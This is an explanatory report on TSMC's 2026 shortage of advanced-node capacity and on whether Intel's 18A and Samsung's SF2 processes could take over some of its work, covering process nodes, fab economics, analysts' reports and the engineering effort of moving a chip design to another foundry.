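# Intel 18A and Samsung as alternatives to TSMC in the chip shortage of 2026

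## Foundries, process nodes and TSMC's lead

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's most advanced processors, including the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. It manufactures them for companies such as Nvidia, Apple and AMD, which design the chips and sell them under their own names. In 2026 these customers wanted more chips than TSMC could produce, and they were reportedly considering the only two other companies able to make chips of the same generation, Intel in the United States and Samsung Electronics in South Korea. Intel's newest process in volume production is called 18A. Samsung's is SF2, its first "2 nanometre" process. Whether Intel and Samsung can take over some of TSMC's work depends partly on their technology and partly on how slowly the industry moves.

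A foundry manufactures chips for other companies, called chip designers, to their designs. TSMC operates only as a foundry, while Samsung and Intel each have a foundry division and also sell their own chips. All three make logic chips, the processors that carry out calculations. Memory chips are made in different factories, and Samsung is the only one of the three that makes them in quantity.

### From design to server

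Nvidia designs the Rubin GPU, its new processor for AI data centres in 2026, and a foundry manufactures it. Nvidia's engineers have to choose a manufacturing process long before they finish the design, because the transistors and the wiring above them must follow the rules of that process. The foundry supplies these rules in a process design kit (PDK), a set of files that describe how its transistors behave and which shapes its machines can print. The engineers use the kit to design the chip, check the result in simulation and send the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. Changes after tape-out are slow and expensive because the foundry turns the layout into a set of masks, the patterned plates from which its machines print the circuit.

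According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, TSMC makes Rubin on a variant of N3, its 3-nanometre process. Over several months, the factory builds up many copies of the circuit, layer by layer, on a wafer, a disc of silicon 12 inches across. Each copy is a die. Some dies never work because a stray particle or a slight misprint has ruined part of the circuit. The share that work is the yield, and a low yield raises the cost of every good chip.

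A working die still needs memory, packaging and testing before it becomes a product. Lapedus notes in *Foundryecosystem Report* that Rubin needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. These come from memory makers such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging joins the dies and memory into one unit. TSMC's main method is CoWoS, though Chiam and colleagues point out that outside packaging companies such as SPIL and Amkor have also done this work. Specialist firms, including KYEC in Taiwan, test the chips. NVIDIA names TSMC, SPIL and KYEC among its wafer and chip partners for the Rubin platform, and Foxconn, Pegatron and Quanta among the companies that build the servers. Data centre operators buy the finished racks.

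A hold-up at any of these companies delays the whole product. Lapedus reported that Rubin's production ramp slipped because of trouble qualifying the newest memory from SK Hynix and, to a lesser extent, Micron. More wafers from another foundry would therefore help Nvidia only if it could also get enough memory and packaging.

### Nodes and their names

Each generation of chip manufacturing technology is called a node, or process. TSMC's A14 will succeed its 2-nanometre node, N2. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it takes five to seven years to develop such a node, build the capacity and bring it to volume production. In July 2026 A14 was at the test-chip stage, with a yield close to 90% on a block of memory cells, and customers had begun to tape out designs for it. Risk production, the small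 early batches that prove a process before mass production, should follow in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

Until the 1990s, the number in a node's name roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off. Now the numbers only label successive products. "A14" stands for 14 angstroms, or 1.4 nanometres. If that were a real length, the step down from 2 nanometres would halve the area of every feature and fit twice as many transistors on a chip, but TSMC promises a density gain of close to 20%. The names of A14's two derivatives, both due in 2029, do not match their dimensions either. A13 shrinks the A14 layout by 3% in each direction, rather than the 7% its name implies. A12 has a lower number still, although it uses the A14 platform with the power supply moved to the back of the wafer.

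One node number can also cover quite different processes. Chiam and colleagues write that the first version of TSMC's N3 was expensive and had yield problems, and that customers adopted the node more widely only after TSMC released a simpler, cheaper version.

Process numbers are even less reliable for comparing companies, because each company picks its own. In 2021 Intel renamed a version of its 10-nanometre process "Intel 7", arguing that it matched rivals' 7-nanometre processes. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) classes Panther Lake, Intel's first 18A processor, as a 2-nanometre device alongside Samsung's Exynos 2600, although the name 18A, read literally, would imply 1.8 nanometres, finer than TSMC's N2 or Samsung's SF2. A useful comparison needs measured quantities, such as transistors per square millimetre, speed at a given power, and yield on dies of similar size.

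### Three companies, very unequal

Chiam and colleagues say that Intel and Samsung are TSMC's only competitors at the leading edge, and that TSMC has a clear technology lead over both. The next largest foundries by revenue, SMIC in China, UMC in Taiwan and GlobalFoundries in the United States, do not make 3- or 2-nanometre chips.

Foundry market shares depend heavily on what the analyst counts. The figures the press quotes most often, from Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), cover foundry revenue from all nodes, including old ones used for cheap power and display chips. A wider measure, "Foundry 2.0", adds packaging and test companies, mask makers, and the factories of companies that manufacture their own non-memory chips (Counterpoint Research, *Global Foundry 2.0 Revenue Rises 23% YoY in Q1 2026*,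 2026). TSMC's share of that larger total is smaller. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, forecast that share for all of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* relays a Counterpoint figure for Intel.

| Source | What the share covers | Period | TSMC | Samsung | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | Foundry revenue, all nodes | Q3 2026 | 75% | 6.4% | not listed |
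| TrendForce | Foundry revenue, all nodes | Q2 2026 | 72.5% | 5.9% | not in the top ten |
| Zeng | Wider market | 2026 (forecast) | 44% | – | – |
| Tom's Hardware | Wider market | 2025 | – | – | 6% |

The narrower rankings leave out Intel because most of its foundry division's revenue comes from Intel's own product divisions, which pay it to make their processors. The division had revenue of $4.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, more than the $3.26 billion that TrendForce gives for Samsung's foundry business in the second quarter of 2026. But its sales to other companies were still very small.

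None of these shares refers to advanced nodes alone, the part of the market that matters here, but TSMC's accounts allow a rough minimum estimate of its lead over Samsung in them. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 77% of its wafer revenue from nodes of 7 nanometres and below. If wafers brought in only three quarters of its total revenue of $40.2 billion, which is a cautious assumption, advanced wafers earned about $23 billion, seven times what Samsung's foundry earned from all nodes. Even if all of Samsung's foundry revenue had come from advanced nodes, TSMC would have had about 88% of the two companies' combined sales there. Advanced nodes rose to 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, with 41% from the 3- and 2-nanometre nodes, as 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

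### How TSMC came to lead

When TSMC opened in 1987, chip companies generally owned their factories, and a firm without one had to rent spare capacity from a possible rival. TSMC offered to make other companies' designs and never to compete with them. That promise still matters because a designer hands its foundry the plans of an unreleased product and then depends on it for deliveries. Samsung competes with Apple in phones and with Qualcomm in phone processors, and Intel competes with AMD in processors. Wei lists customer trust with technology and manufacturing as the three things that win foundry business. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Intel gave the claim some support when it had TSMC make parts of its Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake processors on N3.

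Much of the rest of TSMC's lead came from volume. Every wafer gives engineers more data on where defects arise, so a foundry that runs more wafers can usually raise its yield sooner. N3 went first into phones and PCs, from 2023, and the main families of AI processors converged on it only in 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues. TSMC therefore had three years of practice on smaller dies before it made the large AI dies, on which a single defect wastes more silicon. Revenue from high volume also pays for factories. TSMC planned capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026. Samsung's entire foundry revenue in 2025 was $12.6 billion, according to TrendForce figures that Nenni summarised on the industry forum SemiWiki.

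TSMC's rivals also had manufacturing problems. Intel had the most advanced manufacturing in the world for decades, but its 10-nanometre process, due around 2016, did not reach volume production until 2019. TSMC had begun mass production of its comparable 7-nanometre process in 2018, and Intel has been trying to catch up ever since. Samsung kept closer to TSMC's timetable but had trouble making enough working chips. Low yields at 3 nanometres cost it customers, according to the figures and commentary that Nenni passed on, and in the third quarter of 2026 Counterpoint Research still saw better yield on SF2 as the key to winning advanced orders. Intel's history is a reason not to treat TSMC's lead as permanent, but it also shows that recovering from one late node can take a decade.

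### Why supply cannot rise quickly

High prices and full order books take several years to bring in new chip supply. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told analysts that a new factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* cites estimates from the engineering company Exyte that construction takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, where permits take longer and builders do not work around the clock.

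Fabs also take time to start production after construction is finished. TSMC had completed construction of its second Arizona fab by April 2026. In July it was about to start moving in equipment, and it expects volume production of 3-nanometre chips there in the second half of 2027. Two other new N3 fabs are due to start production, one in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and one in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2028.

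The Kumamoto plant gives the clearest indication of the cost of capacity. The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, as reported by TrendForce, put the investment at $17 billion. Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026) cites a Taiwanese government filing that gives the plant's capacity as 15,000 wafers a month. That comes to more than $1.1 billion for every thousand wafers of monthly capacity. The plant's capacity is equal to about 9% of TSMC's target for total 3-nanometre capacity, which Zeng gives as 165,000 wafers a month.

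Fabs for newer nodes cost more to build. TechSpot puts a 2-nanometre fab at $25 billion to $35 billion, including equipment. TSMC's Arizona programme averages about $22 billion per facility, based on the $265 billion for 12 facilities reported in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), but some of those facilities are packaging plants. Intel's undated *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* gives an older figure of about $10 billion for a typical fab, with 1,200 production tools and three to five years of construction.

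Quartz (2026) reports that machines account for 70% to 80% of the cost of a fab. The most expensive are the lithography systems that print the circuit patterns. ASML, a Dutch company, has a near-monopoly on the extreme-ultraviolet systems that leading-edge chips require. Its newest model costs about $380 million, and in 2024 the company sold only 44 extreme-ultraviolet machines across all models.

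Construction in the United States costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan, according to TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, in TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026). If the building is a quarter of a fab's total cost in Taiwan and the machines cost the same in both places, a whole fab costs 1.75 to 2 times as much in the United States, which is close to Exyte's estimate of double.

According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC is limited by cleanroom space, the filtered, vibration-free halls that must be built before tools can be installed. Money is probably not the constraint, and TSMC's Huang said in July that the company plans with its toolmakers well in advance and foresaw no equipment bottleneck. Cleanrooms need land and builders, and Lee and Blanchard, reporting for Reuters, quote Huang on the limited number of construction workers in Arizona and the scarcity of land in Taiwan.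 He added that the newest nodes have to start in Taiwan, next to the research teams, and can move abroad only once they are stable.

Intel and Samsung face the same delays as TSMC. By Wei's figures, a fab that any of the three companies began in December 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. Extra supply before then has to come from fabs that already exist or are under construction.

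## The TSMC shortage and the reports of January 2026

On 15 January 2026, Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, told TSMC's managers that the company had been short of capacity for its AI customers for about two years, according to LSEG's transcript, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Between 14 and 29 January, several news reports and a bank's research note linked this shortage to Intel and Samsung. Their evidence ranged from TSMC's own statements to analysts' reasoning about what its customers would probably do.

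### Nvidia and Broadcom ask for more chips

The first report was Qianer Liu's *TSMC Can't Make AI Chips Fast Enough* (2026) in The Information. Broadcom, which orders Google's AI processors, the tensor processing units (TPUs), from TSMC, had repeatedly asked for more capacity in the preceding months, and Nvidia had also asked for more. TSMC told both companies it could not give them as much as they wanted, according to two people with direct knowledge of the discussions. Newsquawk's *TSMC (TSM) can't make AI chips fast enough, according to The Information* (2026) gave traders a summary on 14 January, the day before TSMC's results.

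Part of this was already public in November 2025, when TSMC's C.C. Wei told reporters in Taiwan that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had come to ask for more chips. Huang, standing next to him, agreed. The reports of Broadcom's requests and TSMC's refusals rest on unnamed sources, but they became more credible in March, when Natarajan Ramachandran, a marketing director at Broadcom, told Reuters that TSMC was approaching the limits of its capacity, according to TrendForce's *Broadcom Reportedly Flags TSMC Capacity as 2026 Bottleneck* (2026).

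The size of the shortage is much less certain. TechSpot wrote that Wei had told investors TSMC's most advanced lines could meet only a third of demand. But on the January call he gave no ratio and said only that capacity was "very tight". Buyers who expect to receive only part of their order also have a reason to ask for more than they need, which can make a shortage look larger than it is.

### TSMC's announcement of 15 January

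The next day TSMC announced that it would spend $52 billion to $56 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, up from $40.9 billion in 2025 and $29.8 billion in 2024. Advanced processes would get 70% to 80% of the money. The company expected its revenue to grow by close to 30%.

Wei told analysts that he too was "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI was real, because a mistake on this scale would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent three or four months questioning his customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances. When he asked whether they would have enough electricity for their data centres, they answered that they had planned for it five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. The technology newsletter Stratechery took this as an admission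 that the industry was short of chips, not power.

TSMC's announcement is the best evidence from that month that the shortage was real, since the company was committing its own money. The cloud companies' assurances are weaker evidence because if TSMC builds too many factories, it bears most of the cost, while its customers and their customers get plentiful supply and probably better prices.

Wei said the new spending would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He said TSMC was spending for 2028 and 2029, when he hoped the gap would narrow. Until then, the company would try to get more wafers out of its existing fabs and convert some 5-nanometre equipment to N3.

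Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked on the same call whether TSMC might lose business to Intel. He mentioned that the US president had spoken of Nvidia and Apple as possible partners for Intel's foundry, so the idea was already circulating two weeks before the reports that made it widely known. Wei called the competitor formidable but said he was not afraid of it. He said a designer needs two to three years to learn a new process and design a product for it, then another one to two years to raise production. On that estimate, a designer that started work with Intel in January 2026 would have a product ready in 2028 or 2029 and reach high volume between 2029 and 2031. Wei had an interest in stressing the obstacles, but his estimate is relevant to all the reports that followed.

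### Why TSMC had not built more

If a fab takes two to three years to build, the supply of chips in 2026 depended largely on what TSMC spent in 2023 and 2024. The totals that its finance chief, Wendell Huang, gave on the January call imply that TSMC spent an average of $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022 and about $30 billion in each of the next two years. Spending therefore fell slightly just as the AI boom began. Chiam and colleagues point out that it didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, and they describe TSMC as having been caught unprepared.

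TSMC had a commercial reason to be cautious, since a fab costs nearly as much to own when it is half empty as when it is full. Huang named high utilisation first among the reasons for TSMC's rising profitability. In the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, van Gerven (2026), in *Throwing AI caution to the wind, TSMC announces massive capex hike*, adds that the company had been through many booms and busts. He takes Wei's remark "We used to be conservative" to acknowledge that TSMC had held back on capacity. In the transcript, however, Wei is talking about TSMC's growth forecasts, so the remark is a weaker admission than the article implies.

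TSMC also normally stopped adding capacity to a node once it reached the planned level, as Wei explained in October 2026, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese translation of that month's call. This practice suited an earlier pattern of demand. Sunny Lin, an analyst at UBS, said in January that a node's revenue used to peak in its second or third year of mass production, whereas TSMC's recent nodes could still earn more in their fourth or fifth. N3 began to earn revenue in 2023, so AI customers arrived in large numbers at about the time when TSMC would once have expected demand for the node to level off.

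TSMC's record budget for 2026 was about as large in proportion to its sales as its spending in 2025. The company spent 34% of its $122 billion in revenue in 2025, and in January it planned to spend between 33% and 35% of the revenue it was then forecasting for 2026. The budget was therefore less of a break with the past than Van Gerven suggested in writing that the company was no longer playing it safe.

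### Why N3 was the tightest node

Nvidia made its previous AI processors, Blackwell, on an older TSMC process and moved to N3 with Rubin. Google moved to N3 with its seventh-generation TPU and Amazon with its third-generation Trainium chip, while AMD uses the node for parts of its MI400. Each Rubin system also needs other chips made on N3, including Nvidia's Vera processor and network switches. These chips added to demand for the phone and PC chips that had previously filled the node, such as Apple's iPhone and Mac processors.

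Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to run the node at more than 100% of its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some production steps to other fabs. These figures come from their firm's model, but TSMC's accounts support the general picture. N3 brought in 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and 33% in the third quarter of 2026, while total revenue rose from $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, N3 sales grew by about 60% in three quarters. Higher prices account for some of that growth, but supply was still growing while the shortage persisted.

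TSMC has chosen not to raise its prices to the point where some buyers give up. Huang described its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic" and said that price increases in recent years had only covered inflation in its costs. TSMC therefore has to decide who gets the wafers. According to Chiam and colleagues, it gave AI customers clear priority in 2026 because their chips are larger, need more complex packaging and account for most of its growth.

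During the shortage, Nvidia was getting more wafers than before and wanted still more, while makers of phone and PC chips risked losing wafers they already had. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the year's N3 phone wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, if Nvidia could get the memory and packaging for them. They thought higher memory prices might reduce phone sales enough to free some of these wafers. In January, Wei had seen no sign of that, because TSMC mostly makes chips for expensive phones, whose buyers care less about the price of memory.

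A designer without enough N3 capacity could keep selling its old products for longer, move to N2, or turn to Intel or Samsung. But Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that large allotments of N2 were also nearly sold out and that TSMC was urging customers to apply for capacity as far ahead as the second quarter of 2027.

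### The Deutsche Bank note

On 19 January Jukan, a well-known leaker of technology news, summarised on X a research note by a Deutsche Bank team led by Robert Sanders. The Taiwanese site TechNews reported his post the next day, and a user of the SemiWiki forum copied the article in English (jiakun0618, in *TSMC faces a capacity shortage, leading six major foundries to choose Samsung*). Tsai and Chen's *TSMC capacity crunch signals opportunity for Samsung's advanced nodes*, in the trade paper DIGITIMES, also covered the bank's view of the shortage and of Samsung's opportunity. The note's existence and main argument are therefore well established, but its claims about individual customers are known chiefly through Jukan's summary and the articles based on it.

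According to that summary, Deutsche Bank's analysts wrote that N3 was sold out for 2026 and that orders were backing up into 2027. The shortage had spread from advanced packaging to wafers. TSMC's new budget exceeded the bank's forecast of $50 billion and the market's average forecast of $46 billion. The analysts concluded that TSMC's spending plan for 2025 had been too conservative.

The analysts named Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Qualcomm and MediaTek as customers that now had to look beyond TSMC, despite the mixed records of Intel and Samsung as foundries. They thought Qualcomm and AMD were the most likely to consider Samsung. Apple and Broadcom were reportedly evaluating Intel's technology. The analysts expected most customers to look first at Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, and its SF2P process. They thought Intel's 14A had potential but still needed much work.

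The bank also expected TSMC's share of advanced foundry work to fall from 95% to 90%, though the published summary gives no year. The starting figure is plausible, since TSMC's accounts imply that it made at least 88% of the advanced sales of TSMC and Samsung combined. The drop would double its rivals' share from 5% to 10%, but TSMC's sales could still grow. If the market grew by 30% over the same period, TSMC's sales would rise by 23% and its rivals' sales would rise to 2.6 times their earlier level.

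All of this is analysts' inference. Sanders and his colleagues had TSMC's published figures and knowledge of the industry, but the summary does not indicate that any customer had told them of a decision. They were repeating other people's reports about Apple and Broadcom, and judging what was likely for Qualcomm and AMD.

The claims became stronger as others repeated them. The TechNews article described orders as "backlogged into 2027", which DIGITIMES turned into capacity "fully booked through 2027". The title of the SemiWiki post states that six companies are choosing Samsung over Intel, and mistakenly calls them foundries. The post itself calls Samsung the "preferred outsourcing partner" of four of them, but in the passage it quotes, the bank's analysts wrote only that the Taylor factory was probably the first choice for customers seeking another supplier. On 21 January, van Gerven (2026),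 in *TSMC’s capacity crunch leaves door ajar for Intel and Samsung*, extended The Information's account of Nvidia and Broadcom to AMD, Apple and Qualcomm by analogy, without new evidence of refusals. By 2 February, *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026), a summary by the research firm TechInsights, presented the customers' search as a fact about the market and described the shortage as "forcing" some of them to consider Samsung and Intel.

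### Apple, Nvidia and Intel

On 28 January DIGITIMES reported, citing unnamed people in the supply chain, that Apple and Nvidia might give some of their production to Intel in 2028. Tom's Hardware noted that neither company had confirmed the plans.

The more detailed report concerned Feynman, the GPU platform that Nvidia plans for 2028. Longport, a brokerage's news service, relays that the arrangement with Intel would be small in volume and limited to less important parts. TSMC would still make the GPU dies, which do the calculating. Intel would make some of the input and output dies, which carry data to and from the GPU dies, on either 18A or 14A. It would also package some of the finished processors with EMIB, its method of joining dies. HotHardware's *Intel Reportedly Wins Slice Of NVIDIA's 2028 GPU Chip Packaging* puts TSMC's share of the packaging at 75%, which leaves Intel 25%, and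 adds that Nvidia's use of Intel's newest processes would depend on better yields.

Apple's candidates were the basic versions of its M-series processors, used in cheaper Macs and tablets. TrendForce, citing Tom's Hardware, explains that these chips are small and cheap to package, and that Apple can tolerate more variation in their yield and performance than in its best products. Small dies also suit a process that still has many defects. The same TrendForce article reports doubts about whether Intel would have enough advanced capacity for outside customers by 2028. It also mentions a much more speculative suggestion, from the site Wccftech, that Nvidia might move gaming GPUs to Intel.

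Reports differed on whether Apple and Nvidia were planning to move some production to Intel or only considering it. Longport wrote that Nvidia "plans to shift" part of its manufacturing. Tom's Hardware wrote that both companies were "considering" a move, as did van Gerven (2026) in *Apple and Nvidia looking at partial production shift to Intel*, who added that Nvidia was still evaluating 14A. "Considering" fits the details better, because DIGITIMES's sources said in January 2026 that Nvidia would use 18A or 14A, and a company that has not chosen between two processes has probably not placed an order for either.

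The shortage was only one of the motives. Tom's Hardware listed it alongside worries about geopolitics, pressure from the US government and possible tariffs on chips made abroad. HotHardware thought that politics and the appearance of diversification explained Nvidia's interest better than Intel's technology did. The date supports that reading, because chips from Intel in 2028 would come too late for the shortage of 2026 and 2027 and would arrive just as TSMC expected its own new factories to start narrowing the gap. That delay would matter less to a company seeking protection against tariffs or a crisis over Taiwan than to one worried only about wafers.

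### Evaluating and ordering

A designer can evaluate a foundry's process at modest cost by studying its design kit and having a few test chips made, and can then decide not to order. An order commits money to a particular product and volume. The January reports described only evaluations by the six companies in the Deutsche Bank note.

| Customer | Alternative | Basis of the claim | Furthest step reported |
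|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Intel, for basic M-series chips | Unnamed supply-chain sources; Deutsche Bank | Evaluating |
| Nvidia | Intel, for some input/output dies and packaging | Unnamed supply-chain sources | Evaluating |
| Broadcom | Intel | Deutsche Bank, repeating other reports | Evaluating |
| Qualcomm and AMD | Samsung | Deutsche Bank's judgement | Likely to consider |
| MediaTek | None specified | Deutsche Bank's judgement | Needs an alternative |

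Tesla, by contrast, had signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung six months earlier. A TSMC customer can also benefit from evaluating another chipmaker without ever placing an order. The evaluation gives the customer more bargaining power when TSMC sets prices and allocates capacity, and Chiam and colleagues note that working with Intel earns goodwill from the US government. Reports that a company is considering Intel are therefore plausible, but they are weak evidence that it will place an order.

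### The shortage by October 2026

In April Huang said that TSMC's 2026 capital spending would be near the top of the January range, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that in July the company raised the range to between $60 billion and $64 billion, citing stronger demand for AI and high-performance computing than it had expected.

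On its 15 October call, the company kept that budget and raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to 44%, from close to 30% in January (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026)). The budget was therefore still only about 35% of expected revenue. Huang again promised that spending in 2026 to 2028 would be much higher than the $101 billion of the previous three years. TSMC gave no figure for 2027, but the average forecast in a Bloomberg survey was $75 billion, and UBS expected $90 billion.

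The shortage had not eased. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that, by TSMC's own assessment, demand still exceeded supply, and that the company expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026. TSMC said this on a day when Asian chip shares were falling because investors worried that AI companies might slow down or run short of money, so it had a motive to sound confident. But it had also checked its customers' word by sending its own teams to inspect the construction and power supply of American data centres. Equipment had also become harder to get. In July Huang had foreseen no bottleneck, but in October he said tools were in tight supply, although TSMC had planned its purchases in advance.

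TSMC responded by adding capacity at an older node, which it does not usually do. It was already building additional 3-nanometre capacity at three sites, and in October it announced another N3 fab in Tainan. It was also still converting 5-nanometre equipment, and it expected to more than double the yearly capacity of its N2 family in 2027. After listing these measures, Wei said that TSMC did not mean to leave business to others and wanted every opportunity it could take. The Taiwanese site NOWnews put the remark in its headline, *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (吳, 2026). According to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026), people in the supply chain thought TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more and more openly on the call.

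Wei was describing an intention, and on the same call TSMC conceded that it could not meet all demand in 2027. Intel and Samsung could win the orders TSMC cannot fill before its new fabs are running, if they can make the chips. Wei also confirmed that TSMC was in talks to use part of Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build, for more capacity, on condition that TSMC runs the plant. TSMC expects to be producing at four additional N3 fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan by the end of 2028. Apple and Nvidia would then be comparing Intel with a TSMC that has far more capacity than it had in January 2026.

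## What changing foundry requires

C.C. Wei's estimate implies that a TSMC customer moving to Intel or Samsung needs three to five years to reach high volume. A customer moving an existing chip spends much of that time repeating engineering work. How much work it repeats and what it gains depend on the chip.

### Why an N3 design cannot simply go to another factory

Engineers first describe a chip in code, which specifies how data moves between its circuits on each tick of its clock. Software then turns the code into a layout, the exact shapes that the factory prints. The layout fits only one foundry, so moving to another means generating a new layout from the same code.

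Design software assembles the layout from a standard cell library, a catalogue of small ready-made circuits that follow the foundry's rules. The library for a node such as N2 holds tens of thousands of cells. *The EDA Primer*, a SemiAnalysis guide to chip design (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), gives this figure and describes replacing the library as the first step in moving a design to another foundry, and the one that causes the most rework. TSMC, Intel and Samsung each choose their own gate spacing, wire spacing and cell height (All About Industries, *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*), so one company's cells do not fit another's grid.

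Moving from N3 to 18A or SF2 changes the transistor as well. In N3, current flows through upright silicon fins, and designers make a transistor stronger by adding fins. Wong and colleagues write that Apple builds its fast processor cores from alternating rows of three-fin and two-fin cells, and the rest of the chip from smaller cells. The gate-all-around transistors in 18A and SF2 use stacked silicon sheets instead of fins, so these choices of fin count have no exact equivalent.

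Designers also mix transistors that switch on at different voltages, because those that switch on at lower voltages are faster but leak more power. TSMC's recent nodes offer at least six voltage options, while the first version of 18A had four. A design that relies on six of them needs rebalancing on that version, although Intel's 18A-P removes this problem.

TSMC's largest customers would lose the most by switching. Apple, Nvidia and AMD have departments that work with TSMC on custom cells, which Wong and colleagues say can improve on the standard library by as much as 15%. These companies would have to start that work again at Intel or Samsung, and a fair comparison between foundries would have to include it.

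### From design kit to working chip

The designer first signs a non-disclosure agreement, because foundries keep their process design kits secret. The early kits are rough, and the foundry revises them for years as it develops the process. Wong and colleagues describe the main versions and give the dates for 18A:

| Kit version | What it is based on | What designers can do with it | Intel 18A |
|---|---|---|---|
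| 0.1 to 0.3 | Simulation | Make early estimates, if they are among the foundry's closest customers | Version 0.3 in September 2022 |
| 0.5 | First measurements on silicon | Design test chips and begin real products | Early release in March 2023 |
| 0.9 | Full measurements of how transistors vary | Bring a design close to its final form | "Imminent" in September 2023 |
| 1.0 | A production-ready process | Tape out products | July 2024 |

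With an early kit, the designer simulates parts of its chip to estimate their speed, power use and size on the new process. Test chips then show whether real transistors behave as the kit predicts. They can also give the designer some evidence about defects, for which foundries do not disclose figures. Pratyush Kamal of Siemens EDA, a maker of design software, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Foundry Capacity Is Limiting Who Competes At Leading Edge Nodes* that customers employ their own experts to guess at those figures before negotiating a price.

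A designer changing foundry also needs versions of its licensed circuit blocks for the new process. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 30% of the code in most modern chips is custom. The rest is largely licensed blocks, such as processor cores from Arm or the circuits that connect a chip to memory. Suppliers need several months to prepare and qualify these blocks for a new process, and they have less reason to do so for a foundry with few customers. If a block does not exist for 18A or SF2, the designer has to wait, pay for it or build its own. Design software also has to be prepared for the new process. Cadence, one of the three main suppliers of this software, certified AI-driven design flows for Intel's 18A-P and 14A in August 2026, according to Design & Reuse.

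The engineers can then redo the physical design. They arrange the blocks, place the cells, wire them together and distribute the clock signal. In a processor running at 5 gigahertz, a signal has 0.2 nanoseconds to get from one storage element to the next. Wires and transistors on the new process have different delays, so a path that met this limit at TSMC may miss it at Samsung. The layout must also follow the new foundry's design rules, which can run to more than 1,000 pages. Fixing one problem can cause another, so the engineers revise the layout repeatedly until it passes every check.

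Verification, the work of proving that a design does what it should, takes up to 70% of the effort in a new chip project. A designer that moves an existing chip to another foundry can keep many of its tests because the chip's intended behaviour has not changed. The designer still has to prove that the new layout matches the original code, repeat the timing and power checks, and test any replacement blocks.

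The first chips arrive 8 to 12 weeks after tape-out. Wong and colleagues say this first version rarely goes into production. A serious mistake usually adds months and requires a new set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced chip. The designer also runs chips at high temperature, typically for 72 to 168 hours, to find those likely to fail early. Chips for cars may need up to 1,000 hours. After that, the foundry can begin risk production and, if the yield is good enough, raise the volume.

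### Time and money

Estimates of the total time differ partly because they start at different points. Intel launched its Panther Lake processor 18 months after it released the final 18A kit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel moves closer to building Apple’s entry-level M-series chips on 18A*, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported a similar schedule in November 2025, saying that Apple had a nearly final Intel kit and might receive chips in mid-2027. Wei allowed two to three years for a first product, but he included the time to learn the process, which the other two schedules mostly leave out. A company that has never worked with Intel or Samsung should therefore expect to need closer to two to three years.

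None of these sources estimates the cost of moving a finished design to another foundry, but estimates for designing a chip from scratch suggest an upper limit. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that a fairly large 2-nanometre chip costs $725 million to design, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. Shilov objects in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that this figure assumes the company has no existing designs to reuse. A company moving a chip can keep nearly all of its software, which leaves about $410 million of other work, only part of which has to be repeated.

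Moving a design still costs enough that project leaders have to ask management for a separate budget, Lu Dai, a vice president at Qualcomm, told Smith (2026) in *Qualcomm’s Lu Dai on Bridging the Silicon Divide*. He said companies often give the work to cheaper teams abroad, but this usually saves little time or labour.

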